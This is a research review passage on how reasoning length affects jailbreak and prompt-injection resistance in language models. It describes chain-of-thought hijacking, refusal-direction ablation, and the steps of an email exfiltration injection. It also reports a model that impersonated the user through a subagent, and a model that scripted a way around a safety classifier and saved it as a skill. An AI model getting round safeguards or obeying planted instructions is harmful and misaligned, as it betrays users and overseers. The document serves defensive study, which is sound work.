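So far, an attack has counted as successful only if it affected the final answer. Wu and colleagues also checked the chains of thought, and there more reasoning made the models less resistant to attack. The share of R1-Qwen-14B's chains that resisted planted instructions fell from about 90% with 100 reasoning tokens to fewer than 20% with 16,000. The same model's resistance to revealing secrets in the prompt fell by roughly 60%, and resistance to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% across the models.

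Their explanation applies the formula for repeated attempts to tokens, since each one is another chance to write something harmful. If each token carries a risk of at least *p*, given that nothing harmful has appeared so far, the chance of at least one harmful token in a chain of *L* tokens is at least

1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

With *p* at one in 10,000, this gives 1% for 100 tokens, 9.5% for 1,000 tokens and about 80% for 16,000 tokens.

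The formula assumes that every step carries some minimum risk, which may not be the case. A model that has decided to refuse may write thousands of tokens without any harmful detail. Even without that assumption, lengthening a chain can add harmful tokens but can't remove any, so the direction of the result follows from what the researchers counted. Only the size of the effect is an empirical finding, and forcing models to continue after they would have stopped may have increased it.

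How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants:

- Someone trying to extract a password succeeds if the model writes it down while reasoning about how to protect it.
- A jailbreaking user can take harmful instructions from the chain of thought even if the final answer is a refusal.
- Someone who plants an instruction in a document usually needs to change the model's output or actions, so a mention of the instruction in the reasoning does no harm by itself.

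Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its chain of thought. According to Wu and colleagues, xAI's Grok, a commercial service, also exposed its chain of thought in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually hide the raw text, but participants in a public competition got both o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

Hiding the reasoning also doesn't prevent the model from making a tool call partway through it, and a later refusal can't undo that call. Wu and colleagues told open models that they could write tool calls in their chains of thought. As the reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, Phi-4-reasoning's resistance to planted instructions fell from 100% to about 87%. The calls were simulated, and the model had no built-in ability to use tools, so agents trained to use tools may behave differently.

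### Fewer harmful answers, but more detailed ones

A model that reasons well may also be more useful to the attackers who do get past it. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?*, define the harmfulness of a text as a sum over its topics:

*H* = Σ *f*(*P*ₖ) · *h*(*P*ₖ)

Here *f*(*P*ₖ) is how dangerous topic *P*ₖ is, and *h*(*P*ₖ) is how much detail the text gives about it. Step-by-step instructions on a dangerous subject score much higher than a vague mention of it. Reasoning makes the model less likely to give a dangerous answer, but it can raise *h* when the model does give one.

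Suppose reasoning lowers the chance of a harmful answer from 10% to 4% but makes harmful answers three times as detailed. If harm is proportional to detail, the expected harm rises from 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 to 0.04 × 3 = 0.12. Reasoning reduces the expected harm here only if detail grows by less than a factor of 2.5.

Lu and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off, but the proof depends on strong assumptions. One is that the content a model newly rules out by reasoning is more often dangerous than the content it originally considered safe. They also assume that reasoning always adds detail, whereas a cautious model might use its reasoning to leave details out. The proof therefore shows how the two effects would combine, but their sizes would have to be measured experimentally.

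Researchers used a multi-turn attack designed to draw out detail, and got o1, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 to answer nearly 100% of harmful requests. To compare the answers, they had a judge choose which of two was more harmful and more specific, six times per pair, alternating the order. A success rate that counts every harmful answer equally would miss differences in harm and specificity, so it can fall with more reasoning while the expected harm rises.

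## How extra reasoning weakens a model

Extra reasoning helped models resist attacks mainly when they used it to examine the request. An attacker can fill the chain of thought with something else, such as a puzzle. Many open models also answer harmful requests even after recognising in their reasoning that the requests are harmful.

In a small first experiment for *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave s1-32B, an open reasoning model, the same 100 harmful requests at three lengths of reasoning. The model complied with 27% when they cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned at its normal length, and 80% when the prompt encouraged long step-by-step reasoning. The differences are too large to be chance. But the researchers lengthened the reasoning by changing the prompt, and the new wording may itself have made the model more compliant.

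One jailbreak combines a harmful request with a long, harmless puzzle. The target model works on the puzzle, often for more than five minutes, before it answers the harmful request.

### How the refusal signal shrinks

To find out why this works, Zhao and colleagues examined the activations of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers. They averaged the activations over harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is known as the refusal direction. Earlier research had found that a single direction of this kind largely controls refusals in models without a chain of thought. The strength of the refusal signal for a given prompt is

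*R* = *h* · *v*

where *h* is the activation at the last token of the input and *v* is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the average activation is (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives *v* = (0.6, 0.8). A typical harmful request then scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and a typical harmless one scores 1.4. If long reasoning moved the activation for a harmful request to (2, 3), its score would drop to 3.6, which is closer to the harmless average than to the harmful one.

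The researchers placed the same puzzle before harmless, openly harmful and disguised harmful requests, and stopped the model's reasoning about the puzzle at six lengths between 1,000 and 47,000 tokens. The signal weakened as the reasoning grew for both kinds of harmful request, especially in the later layers. It hardly changed for harmless requests, so long reasoning does not simply push all activations the same way. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern. This experiment is better evidence than the one on s1-32B because it varied only the amount of reasoning on a fixed puzzle.

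The researchers also compared the model's attention to the harmful request with its attention to the puzzle in the prompt. Attention to the request fell relative to the puzzle as the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. Extra tokens in the chain of thought alone would have reduced the weight on both by the same factor, so the model's attention also shifted from the request towards the puzzle.

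In an announcement by Oxford Martin AIGI, an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, co-author Fazl Barez describes the refusal mechanism as becoming too weak to activate. Three interventions support part of that account:

- Removing the refusal direction from Qwen3-14B's activations raised its compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%.
- Adding the direction lowered its compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%.
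- Switching off 60 attention heads, the components that compute separate sets of attention weights, sharply reduced refusals. The researchers had chosen heads whose attention to the request fell as reasoning grew. Switching off random heads had much less effect.

Longer work on a puzzle weakens the signal, and a model without the signal rarely refuses. But the first intervention removed the signal completely, while long reasoning only reduces it, so the experiments don't show that the reduction is large enough to explain the attack's success. A more direct test would restore the signal after a long puzzle and check whether refusals return.

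The signal can also disappear suddenly. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked a similar refusal score through several models' chains of thought. In models with poor safety records, the score stayed about as high as in safer models for most of the reasoning, then collapsed over the last few tokens before the answer. Safer models, such as Phi and the reasoning version of Qwen3, showed little or no drop.

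### Success rates on the models of 2025

Zhao and colleagues attacked four commercial models with 100 harmful requests each. A second language model revised the attack based on the target's replies, so each rate is the share of requests for which this adaptive attack succeeded. The last column gives the best result from three earlier jailbreaks also designed for reasoning models.

| Model | Chain-of-thought hijacking | Best of three earlier attacks |
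|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 65% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 100% | 66% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 94% | 22% |

These rates are now historical. The researchers told OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI about the attack before publishing, and several of the companies were evaluating countermeasures. In a later revision of the paper, the attack succeeded on every request to four Chinese models, including Kimi K2 Thinking, which had complied with only 42% of requests in Young's TEMPEST tests.

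The revision also tested GPT-5-mini at three levels of reasoning effort, with 50 requests at each. The attack succeeded on 36 requests (72%) at minimal effort, 38 (76%) at low effort and 34 (68%) at high effort, differences that could easily be chance. If long reasoning were the main cause, the attack should have been much weaker at minimal effort, where the model does little reasoning. The puzzle may therefore also work by making the request look like part of a harmless exercise. However, Zhao and colleagues note that the effort setting may not directly control the length of the visible reasoning.

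A non-exhaustive literature search found no controlled retest on commercial models from 2026. The forum post *the model flagged its own manipulation in its thinking trace* describes a similar failure in the consumer preview of Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, but its writer could not reproduce the failure on the enterprise version. One user's experience is weak evidence, and the two products may have had different filters.

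### The same model with thinking on and off

Some reasoning models have a switch that turns the chain of thought on or off. Yang (2025), in *The Cost of Thinking*, used it to compare the two modes under four jailbreaks, none of them designed for reasoning models:

- GCG adds an optimised string of characters to the request.
- ICA adds an example of an assistant complying.
- AutoDAN evolves readable prompts through many generations.
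- Virtual Context makes part of the user's text look like the model's own output.

The table shows attack success rates on the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, with thinking off and then on.

| Attack | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 73.3% → 90.2% | 5.6% → 33.3% | 1.0% → 6.2% | 0.8% → 9.2% |
| ICA | 95.0% → 97.3% | 75.6% → 55.2% | 0.6% → 3.1% | 0.2% → 3.3% |
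| AutoDAN | 82.9% → 97.1% | 91.9% → 98.1% | 49.2% → 70.8% | 22.9% → 40.2% |
| Virtual Context | 78.7% → 82.7% | 10.8% → 13.1% | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.4% → 2.1% |

Thinking made the attack more successful in 15 of the 16 comparisons. On the 8B model, the increase ranged from 2 to 17 percentage points. A second set of requests, from HarmBench, gave similar results, but its AutoDAN figures match those in the table to within a tenth of a point. Two sets of requests are unlikely to agree that closely, so one set of figures may have been copied by mistake.

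Yang found far larger gaps for two small models that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning from its R1 model. GCG succeeded on 86.2% of requests to the smaller one, compared with 3.1% for an ordinary model of the same size. Yang used ordinary models for comparison because thinking can't be turned off in the DeepSeek models, but the ordinary models had also had different safety training.

Two commercial models, qwen-plus and Doubao-Seed-1.6-flash, allowed thinking to be switched on or off. Attacks succeeded more often with thinking on in 12 of 16 comparisons, less often in two and equally often in two. To save computation, Yang reused prompts that had worked on open models, so the results are weak evidence of how well an attacker would do by adapting prompts to the commercial ones.

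Part of the measured effect may come from how the outputs were judged. An attack counted as successful only if three language models all marked the output as harmful, which kept false alarms rare. But one example in the judges' instructions includes the chain of thought as well as the answer. If the judges read both in the tests, harmful text in the chain of thought alone could have counted as a success. This could happen only in the thinking mode, because the other mode has no chain of thought.

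Turning thinking off also does not always remove all reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3 8B still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens on competition mathematics problems with thinking off, compared with 11,394 with it on. If some reasoning also remains in jailbreak tests, those tests compare less reasoning with more, and may understate the effect of removing it entirely.

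Most other comparisons, including the one by Ri and colleagues, had similar results. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that ran the many-shot experiments, found in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* that three DeepSeek-R1 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters resisted jailbreaks well with the chain of thought disabled and poorly with it enabled. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) reports that Gemini, Claude and GPT models were also less accurate at detecting attacks on other systems with a small amount of reasoning than with none.

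### Recognising harm and answering anyway

A model might comply with a harmful request because its reasoning obscures the harm, or because it recognizes the harm and answers anyway. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked seven open reasoning models to classify requests as harmful or harmless. The models were almost perfectly accurate, as were ordinary models, but only the reasoning models often gave harmful answers. In its chain of thought, one model called a request for a sexist email unethical and illegal, then wrote the email because the user had asked for it.

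According to In and colleagues, this results from training on mathematics and programming, where a chain of thought first restates the problem and then solves it. A model that learns this pattern may apply it to any request. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) gives further evidence that harmless training can have this effect. After training on ordinary reasoning, models complied with harmful requests even when nobody was attacking them, because their reasoning made the requests seem less harmful. A small amount of training on safety reasoning largely fixed the problem.

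Yang found that harmful answers tended to follow longer chains of thought, and that about a third of them mentioned an educational purpose. About 80% contained a phrase from a list of refusal expressions, which Yang takes as a sign that the model detected that the request was harmful. That figure is weak evidence because the list includes common expressions such as "never" and "is not".

### Repairing the reasoning

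AltTrain, a training method from In and colleagues, tried to break the pattern by teaching a model to restate the request, judge in one sentence whether it is harmful, and then either stop or solve the problem. The training set has only 1,000 examples, about 900 of them harmful, and training an 8-billion-parameter model takes about an hour on a single graphics processor.

The table shows results for models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, before and after AltTrain. The second column is the average compliance rate over six sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks. The third covers harmless requests that sound dangerous.

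| Model size | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Maths and coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 69.8% → 4.5% | 2.0% → 69.6% | 36.1 → 36.3 |
| 7B | 82.2% → 14.3% | 0.0% → 31.6% | 72.6 → 69.5 |
| 8B | 83.5% → 4.8% | 0.4% → 14.0% | 58.1 → 59.8 |
| 14B | 78.8% → 6.4% | 0.8% → 20.8% | 74.4 → 74.6 |
| 32B | 82.5% → 3.7% | 0.0% → 11.2% | 76.0 → 78.0 |

(For the original 32B model, the paper lists a compliance rate of 0% on one of the six sets. The average of 82.5% works only if that figure should be 100%.)

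Most models kept their ability in mathematics and programming, although the 7B model's coding score fell from 77.4 to 70.1. A larger drawback was that models refused more harmless requests. Training with 3,000 examples reduced these refusals to 2.4% for both the 7B and 8B models, with little change in safety or ability. The method also worked against gradual multi-turn attacks, reducing harmful responses from 52.5% to 15% on average.

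The repair depends heavily on the mix of training examples. When half of the 1,000 examples were harmless, the 7B and 8B models still answered about 73% of harmful requests. Tests by In and colleagues don't fully support their view that all three steps are essential. Without the restatement of the request, the 7B model answered fewer harmful requests, refused fewer harmless ones and scored slightly higher on maths and coding. Without the harm assessment, it answered 31.5% of harmful requests, still far below the original 82.2%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning to stop early.

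PreSafe, Chen and colleagues' method, trains a reasoning model to decide whether to refuse a request before it starts its chain of thought. A small classifier first learns which requests a safer model refuses. The safer model can be the same reasoning model with its chain of thought disabled. The developer uses the classifier's judgments to guide the reasoning model's training, then discards the classifier. On six open models, stored prompts from PAIR, an automated jailbreak, succeeded 44% to 69% of the time before training and at most 3.7% of the time afterwards. Scores on mathematics and science tests stayed close to their original levels.

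Another approach does not change the model's parameters. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used a separate safety model to score each step of the reasoning. When a step scored too low, the software inserted the words "Wait, think safely" and the model continued from there. Correcting the first one to three steps was usually enough to make the rest of the reasoning safe.

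Ghosal and colleagues tested this on six open models that reason about images as well as text and compared it with two methods that suppress or shorten the reasoning. They counted an attack as successful if any of three responses contained harmful material, in either the reasoning or the answer.

| Method | Attack success rate | Accuracy on visual mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 63.5% |
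| Suppressing the reasoning | 31.1% | 54.4% |
| Shortening the reasoning | 31.8% | 53.0% |
| Correcting early steps | 5.3% | 63.5% |

The correction added between 0.1 and 0.7 seconds to the average response time in the five models timed. But a mathematics test can't show whether the method makes models refuse harmless requests. Ri and colleagues found that other methods that intervene during reasoning either had little effect or increased such refusals.

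Correcting only the first few steps is also unlikely to stop chain-of-thought hijacking, where the reasoning begins with a harmless puzzle. The safety model would detect nothing harmful until the model began working on the request, perhaps thousands of tokens later. The software would have to monitor the whole chain or restate the original request before the model answers.

### Why the results conflict

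Yang's four attacks were all general, and they usually worked better with thinking on. These results count against one possible explanation, that reasoning protects models against general attacks but not against attacks aimed at reasoning. Attacks aimed at reasoning may still do more damage, as the results for Kimi K2 Thinking suggest, though those two tests used different requests, judges and numbers of attempts. However, Claude 4 Sonnet resisted three earlier attacks of this type at least 78% of the time.

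Differences in training explain more of the conflict between these findings. Zaremba and colleagues found protective effects in OpenAI's o1 models, while most of the evidence for harm comes from open models that learned to reason mainly by solving problems. Of the four open models that Ri and colleagues tested, only GPT-OSS-20B refused more often with thinking on, and OpenAI had trained it to reason about a safety policy. Size matters less than this training. Before AltTrain, the 32B model answered harmful requests as often as the 7B one. But safety training doesn't always protect a model, since hijacking succeeded on 94% of requests to both o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet.

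The content of the reasoning also matters. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. When they shifted its activations away from the refusal direction, it complied with 39% of the requests if they kept its original chain of thought, and 70% if they removed the chain. The original reasoning was about the request, and it helped the model refuse even when its internal refusal signal was weakened. When the model wrote new reasoning with its activations shifted, it complied with 94%. With that new reasoning and normal activations, it still complied with 48%.

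A chain of thought can therefore support or undermine a refusal, depending on its content. This fits the gains that Fu and colleagues measured when GPT-OSS-120B had to piece together a scattered request, and the losses when a puzzle takes up the reasoning. But the models that In and colleagues studied reasoned about the request, recognised the harm and complied anyway. Reasoning seems to protect a model only if it concerns the request and the model has learned to act on what it finds. An experiment could test these two conditions separately by varying the topic of the reasoning while keeping its length fixed, in models with and without safety training.

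If the topic of the reasoning matters, long agent tasks should weaken refusals too, because most of an agent's reasoning is about files, images and search results. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that agents working with images refused harmful requests less often as they made more tool calls. Differences between requests could partly explain this, since some need more calls than others. The researchers therefore also put the original request and image back into the context, which reduced failures to refuse by 7.6% on average. The improvement supports the idea that the model was attending less to the request, but its small size suggests that most failures had other causes.

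## Instructions planted in what an agent reads

Outsiders can plant instructions in the files, web pages and messages that an agent reads. Resistance to these attacks, called indirect prompt injections, improved a great deal in 2026. On a benchmark that both Anthropic and OpenAI use, Claude Fable 5.1 followed planted instructions about once in a thousand attempts. But in coding tasks, an attacker trained on the test scenarios still succeeded in nearly all of them.

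### From an email to a leak

In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden text, which tells the reader to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. The recipient later asks an agent to summarise the inbox. A successful attack then goes like this:

1. The agent calls its mail tool, and the software adds the text of the emails to the context. A person would overlook white letters on a white background, but the model receives them like any other text.
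2. The context now holds two requests, the user's for a summary and the attacker's for a copy of the messages.
3. The model treats the attacker's request as part of its job and writes a call to the forwarding tool.
4. The software carries out the call with the user's own permissions, so the mail server has no reason to block it.
5. The model writes the summary and leaves out what it forwarded.

The model can stop the attack at step 3. After step 4, the messages have leaked, even if the agent then notices the trick and warns the user. Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. If the agent in this example had no way to send anything, it could not leak the messages, though a planted instruction could still distort its summary.

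An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without having to pick a victim, and loses almost nothing each time it fails. Copies of one email tend to succeed or fail together when the same model reads them, so an attacker who finds an email that works can reuse it widely.

### Why a model can't ignore every instruction it reads

Databases once had a similar weakness. Programs mixed their own commands with text from visitors, so a visitor could type a command into a web form and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data.

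A rule to ignore all instructions in files and web pages would make agents much less useful. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to install a program by following its documentation. The agent has to follow the instruction to download certain components, but not an instruction to upload the user's access keys. Both come from a third party and appear in the same file. The model has to work out which of them serves the user's request, and a skilled attacker will make the harmful instruction look like a routine step.

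Direct prompt injection, in which the user tries to override the developer's standing instructions, is easier to resist than indirect injection because labels in the context show which text comes from the developer, and that text has priority. OpenAI tests both kinds with GPT-Red, a model it trained to write attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% on direct attacks and 3.77% on indirect ones. Its sister models Terra and Luna had slightly lower failure rates on indirect attacks, at 3.32% and 2.94%.

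OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next flagship model withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time, about one eighteenth of the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. They still succeeded about 20 times as often as direct attacks, although the two tests use different attacks and may not be equally hard.

These figures probably overstate how well the models resist attacks. OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 and continued the approach with Astra, so the tests mainly measure resistance to a kind of attacker the models had trained against.

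### Every tool result is another opening

An agent takes in new text after every tool call, so a job with 50 calls gives an attacker 50 places to plant an instruction. The model then has to ignore that instruction at every later step for as long as the instruction stays in the context.

An attacker can use this persistence, for example by planting an instruction that tells the agent to wait until it has logged in to some service or the user has approved a change. What an agent reads also affects what it reads next. A product review might suggest consulting another page for details, which may seem harmless, but the attacker can own that page and put much more text there than would fit in a review.

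Agents that delegate work give attackers another opening, because one agent's output becomes the next agent's input. Anthropic found a related case, with no attacker involved, while monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1. A subagent refused to post a code review because a message from another agent was not the user's consent. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent, addressed it as if it were the user, and said that the user had written the review. A separate safeguard blocked the command. Anthropic found workarounds of this general kind in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. But a label that marks an instruction as the user's is only as reliable as the agent that passes it on, so an injected instruction relayed this way would reach the second agent with the user's apparent authority.

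OpenAI tested a related risk by giving agents a browsing task and a simulated message board, where what appeared to be other agents encouraged them to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of the runs in which it found the board, GPT-6 Sol in 11%, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI had revised the test repeatedly to provoke this behaviour, so the rates do not show how often agents would do this in ordinary browsing.

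Agents that never stop give attackers the most openings. In September 2026, OpenAI launched such agents under the name dots. They run on GPT-6 Astra, have their own cloud computers, and follow up on tasks across email, text messages and Slack. In one test of 100 runs, each agent received 500 emails, including 166 attacks by GPT-Red. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded.

The large number of emails makes that result look more conclusive than it is. Emails in the same run share a context, so they are not independent trials. If only the 100 runs count as independent, zero failures are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3% per run, at 95% confidence. An agent also has more reason to become suspicious when a third of its inbox is malicious than when a single bad email arrives in a normal week.

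OpenAI's second test avoids the problem of the suspicious inbox. GPT-Red refined a single email over many rounds, using the agent's replies and tool calls as feedback, and the agent read each version in a fresh context. None of the 2,638 attempts succeeded, even though GPT-Red had information about the agent's tools and its policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, which a real attacker might have to guess.

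Human testers found weaknesses, but their successful attacks typically required a lot of preparation and either a user who had given the agent very broad permission or advanced techniques across several services. Many of the attacks were hard to reproduce. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy in response, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested.

### Instructions that outlast the session

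An injected instruction normally disappears when the session ends and the software discards the context. But many agents keep notes between sessions, such as the user's preferences, facts about a project or procedures that worked. If text on a web page causes an agent to save an instruction in these notes, the software will load that instruction again in the next session.

When an agent rereads an instruction it saved from a web page, the page is no longer in its context. The instruction appears among the agent's own notes, which the model has good reason to trust more than a stranger's page. The attack is also harder to recognise, because saving a note and later following it are both ordinary actions for an agent. The saved instruction may take effect weeks later, in a session where the agent has access to more data or more powerful tools. Someone has to find the note and delete it, because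 closing the original page leaves it in place.

Summaries can have the same effect within one long session. If a summary includes a planted instruction but omits its source, the instruction becomes part of the agent's description of its task.

While monitoring Fable 5.1, Anthropic also found that a near-final version of the model had saved risky instructions on its own initiative. During an outage of a safety classifier, the model wrote a script that would run any command added to a certain text file, in order to get around future outages. It then saved the method as a skill, a file of instructions that later sessions can use. An attacker who induced an agent to save such a skill would gain a lasting foothold, and so would anyone who could add a line to the text file.

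Most injection tests cover a single session, so their success rates don't include attacks by this route. OpenAI came closer to testing it with an experiment that had no attacker, in which dots worked through a series of tasks in one persistent environment while the limits on what they were allowed to do changed between tasks. OpenAI flagged 8.6% of the runs for exceeding the intended limits when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and 19.7% when there were ten. It classed none of the violations as severe. A typical one was carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. An agent that mixes up tasks in this way might also carry over a planted instruction, but the experiment did not test that.

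### Whether thinking helps

A model can use its chain of thought to check who wrote an instruction and whether the user's task requires it. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, the open model QwQ-32B ignored far more planted instructions when it reasoned longer. However, high reasoning effort barely helped against an attacker trained on GPT-5.6 Terra.

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 gives a more direct comparison by testing two other models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with thinking on and off. The attacks came from Shade, an automated tool from the security firm Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search and reinforcement learning. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the newer ones in the same scenarios. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding and 14 computer-use scenarios. In the computer-use scenarios, the agent operates a graphical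 interface. A stronger version for coding had trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

The table gives the success rate per attempt and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. The models ran without Anthropic's additional safeguards against injection.

| Test | Model | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 3.61% (29 of 40) |
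| Coding, older attacker | Sonnet 5 | 0.30% (7 of 40) | 0.15% (4 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 84.94% (40 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 40.30% (40 of 40) |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 3.57% (4 of 14) |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 4.86% (7 of 14) |

Thinking lowered the success rate in four of the six comparisons. The coding results for Opus 5 are hard to interpret because they mix two models. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered many of the requests after a safety classifier had flagged them, and it gave 57% of the valid responses in the test with the older attacker. Sonnet 5 answered all its own requests in that test, so its results are easier to interpret.

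Thinking halved the stronger attacker's success rate against Sonnet 5. If every scenario were equally hard, the attacker would need about five attempts per success instead of two or three. This makes a real difference if the attacker gets only one chance, but little if they can keep trying, because 200 attempts were still enough to break 36 of the 40 scenarios.

The older attacker succeeded 24 times in 8,000 attempts when Sonnet 5 was thinking and 12 times when it wasn't. These successes are too few, and come from too few scenarios, to show that thinking did harm. The computer-use results also depend on few scenarios. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 100 times in 2,800 attempts without thinking and five times with it, but a single scenario in which half of the 200 attempts worked could account for all 100.

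Against the stronger attacker, Opus 5 was more vulnerable with thinking enabled than without it. The fallback to the older model may explain this, or Shade may have learned tricks in training that work best on models that are thinking. Anthropic does not say whether Gray Swan trained Shade against models with thinking enabled.

Older comparisons of results with and without thinking are unreliable for the Claude 5 models. Gray Swan discovered that its earlier runs "without thinking" had left thinking on, because the default in Anthropic's API had changed and newer models reasoned unless the tester switched thinking off. Earlier system cards had therefore compared thinking with thinking, and a small difference between the two columns meant nothing. The figures in the table come from corrected runs. Fable 5.1 can't be compared this way because users can't switch its thinking off.

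Reasoning also gives attackers a format to imitate. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an early version of GPT-Red discovered a new type of direct injection, fake chain of thought. The name suggests that the attacker supplies text that passes for the model's own reasoning. A model that has learned to act on the conclusions of its reasoning may then act on a forged one. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, so training can evidently reduce this weakness a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol's average failure rate on direct attacks is 0.05%, but the weakness may remain, because the rate for one type of attack can be higher than the average.

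### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan's benchmark consists of successful attacks from public competitions, including the one Dziemian and colleagues describe. The edition in the Fable 5.1 card has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios in which the attacker tries to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data, deleting files or making a payment. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models. The table shows the estimated chance of at least one success within a given number of attempts.

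| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% |

The two GPT results come from OpenAI and the others from Anthropic. In Anthropic's comparison, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among the models from other developers, and attacks succeeded against most of those models between 24% and 53% of the time. The test conditions differed. OpenAI's edition had 1,810 attacks, and Astra ran with safeguards on, while the Claude models had their standard classifiers but no protection specific to injection. Anthropic also left out models that had been targeted in the recent competitions, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals. Both companies have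 released newer flagships since these tests, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The benchmark is a useful check on OpenAI's internal figure for Astra. To break 8.5% of scenarios within 15 independent attempts, the average success rate per attempt has to be at least 0.6%:

1 − (1 − 0.006)^15 ≈ 8.6%

That is nearly three times the 0.21% that OpenAI measured with GPT-Red, even though a fixed collection of old attacks cannot adapt to the model.

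Attackers' success also depends on what kind of work the agent is doing. Within 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 4.1% of cases in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. Computer use may be more vulnerable because a screenshot shows trusted and untrusted text in a single image. Software can label an email as coming from outside, but it can't easily label one sidebar on a screen that way.

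However, which of these settings is weaker can depend on the attacker. For Sonnet 5 with thinking, computer use was weaker than coding (2.25% against 0.30%) when the older version of Shade attacked the coding scenarios. When the stronger version attacked them, coding was much weaker, at 19.47%. A company that trusted the agent with code because of the first result would have underestimated the risk from the stronger attacker.

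### Fixed and adaptive attacks on one model

The results for Opus 5 show how much a score depends on the attacker. In all the tests below, the model ran with thinking on and without additional safeguards against injection.

| Test | Attacks | Success per attempt | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed, from competitions | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 attempts |
| Browser use | Fixed, developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 within 10 attempts |
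| Computer use | Shade | 0.18% | 1 of 14 within 200 attempts |
| Coding | Shade, older version | 2.68% | 27 of 40 within 200 attempts |
| Coding | Shade, stronger version | 90.93% | 40 of 40 within 200 attempts |

The highest rate per attempt is more than 200 times the two lowest. Part of this gap comes from differences between the scenarios and from the older model that answered some of the coding requests. But the two coding tests used the same 40 scenarios, and a better attacker alone raised the success rate on them from under 3% to over 90%.

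Anthropic regards the coding tests as stress tests, not as estimates of real risk. It argues that real attackers usually don't know the deployment they are attacking, and that repeated attempts are more likely to be noticed. The first argument is weaker for popular products, because an attacker can subscribe to the same coding agent as the victim and practise on it in private. The victim then sees only the finished attack. The attacker still can't practise on the victim's own files and instructions. The fixed benchmark fits an attacker who reuses published tricks, while the Shade results are closer to one who has practised on a good copy of the target.

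OpenAI rebuilt the setting of Dziemian and colleagues' competition and found that GPT-Red, a trained automated attacker, succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Benchmarks of human-written attacks may therefore understate what an automated attacker can do.

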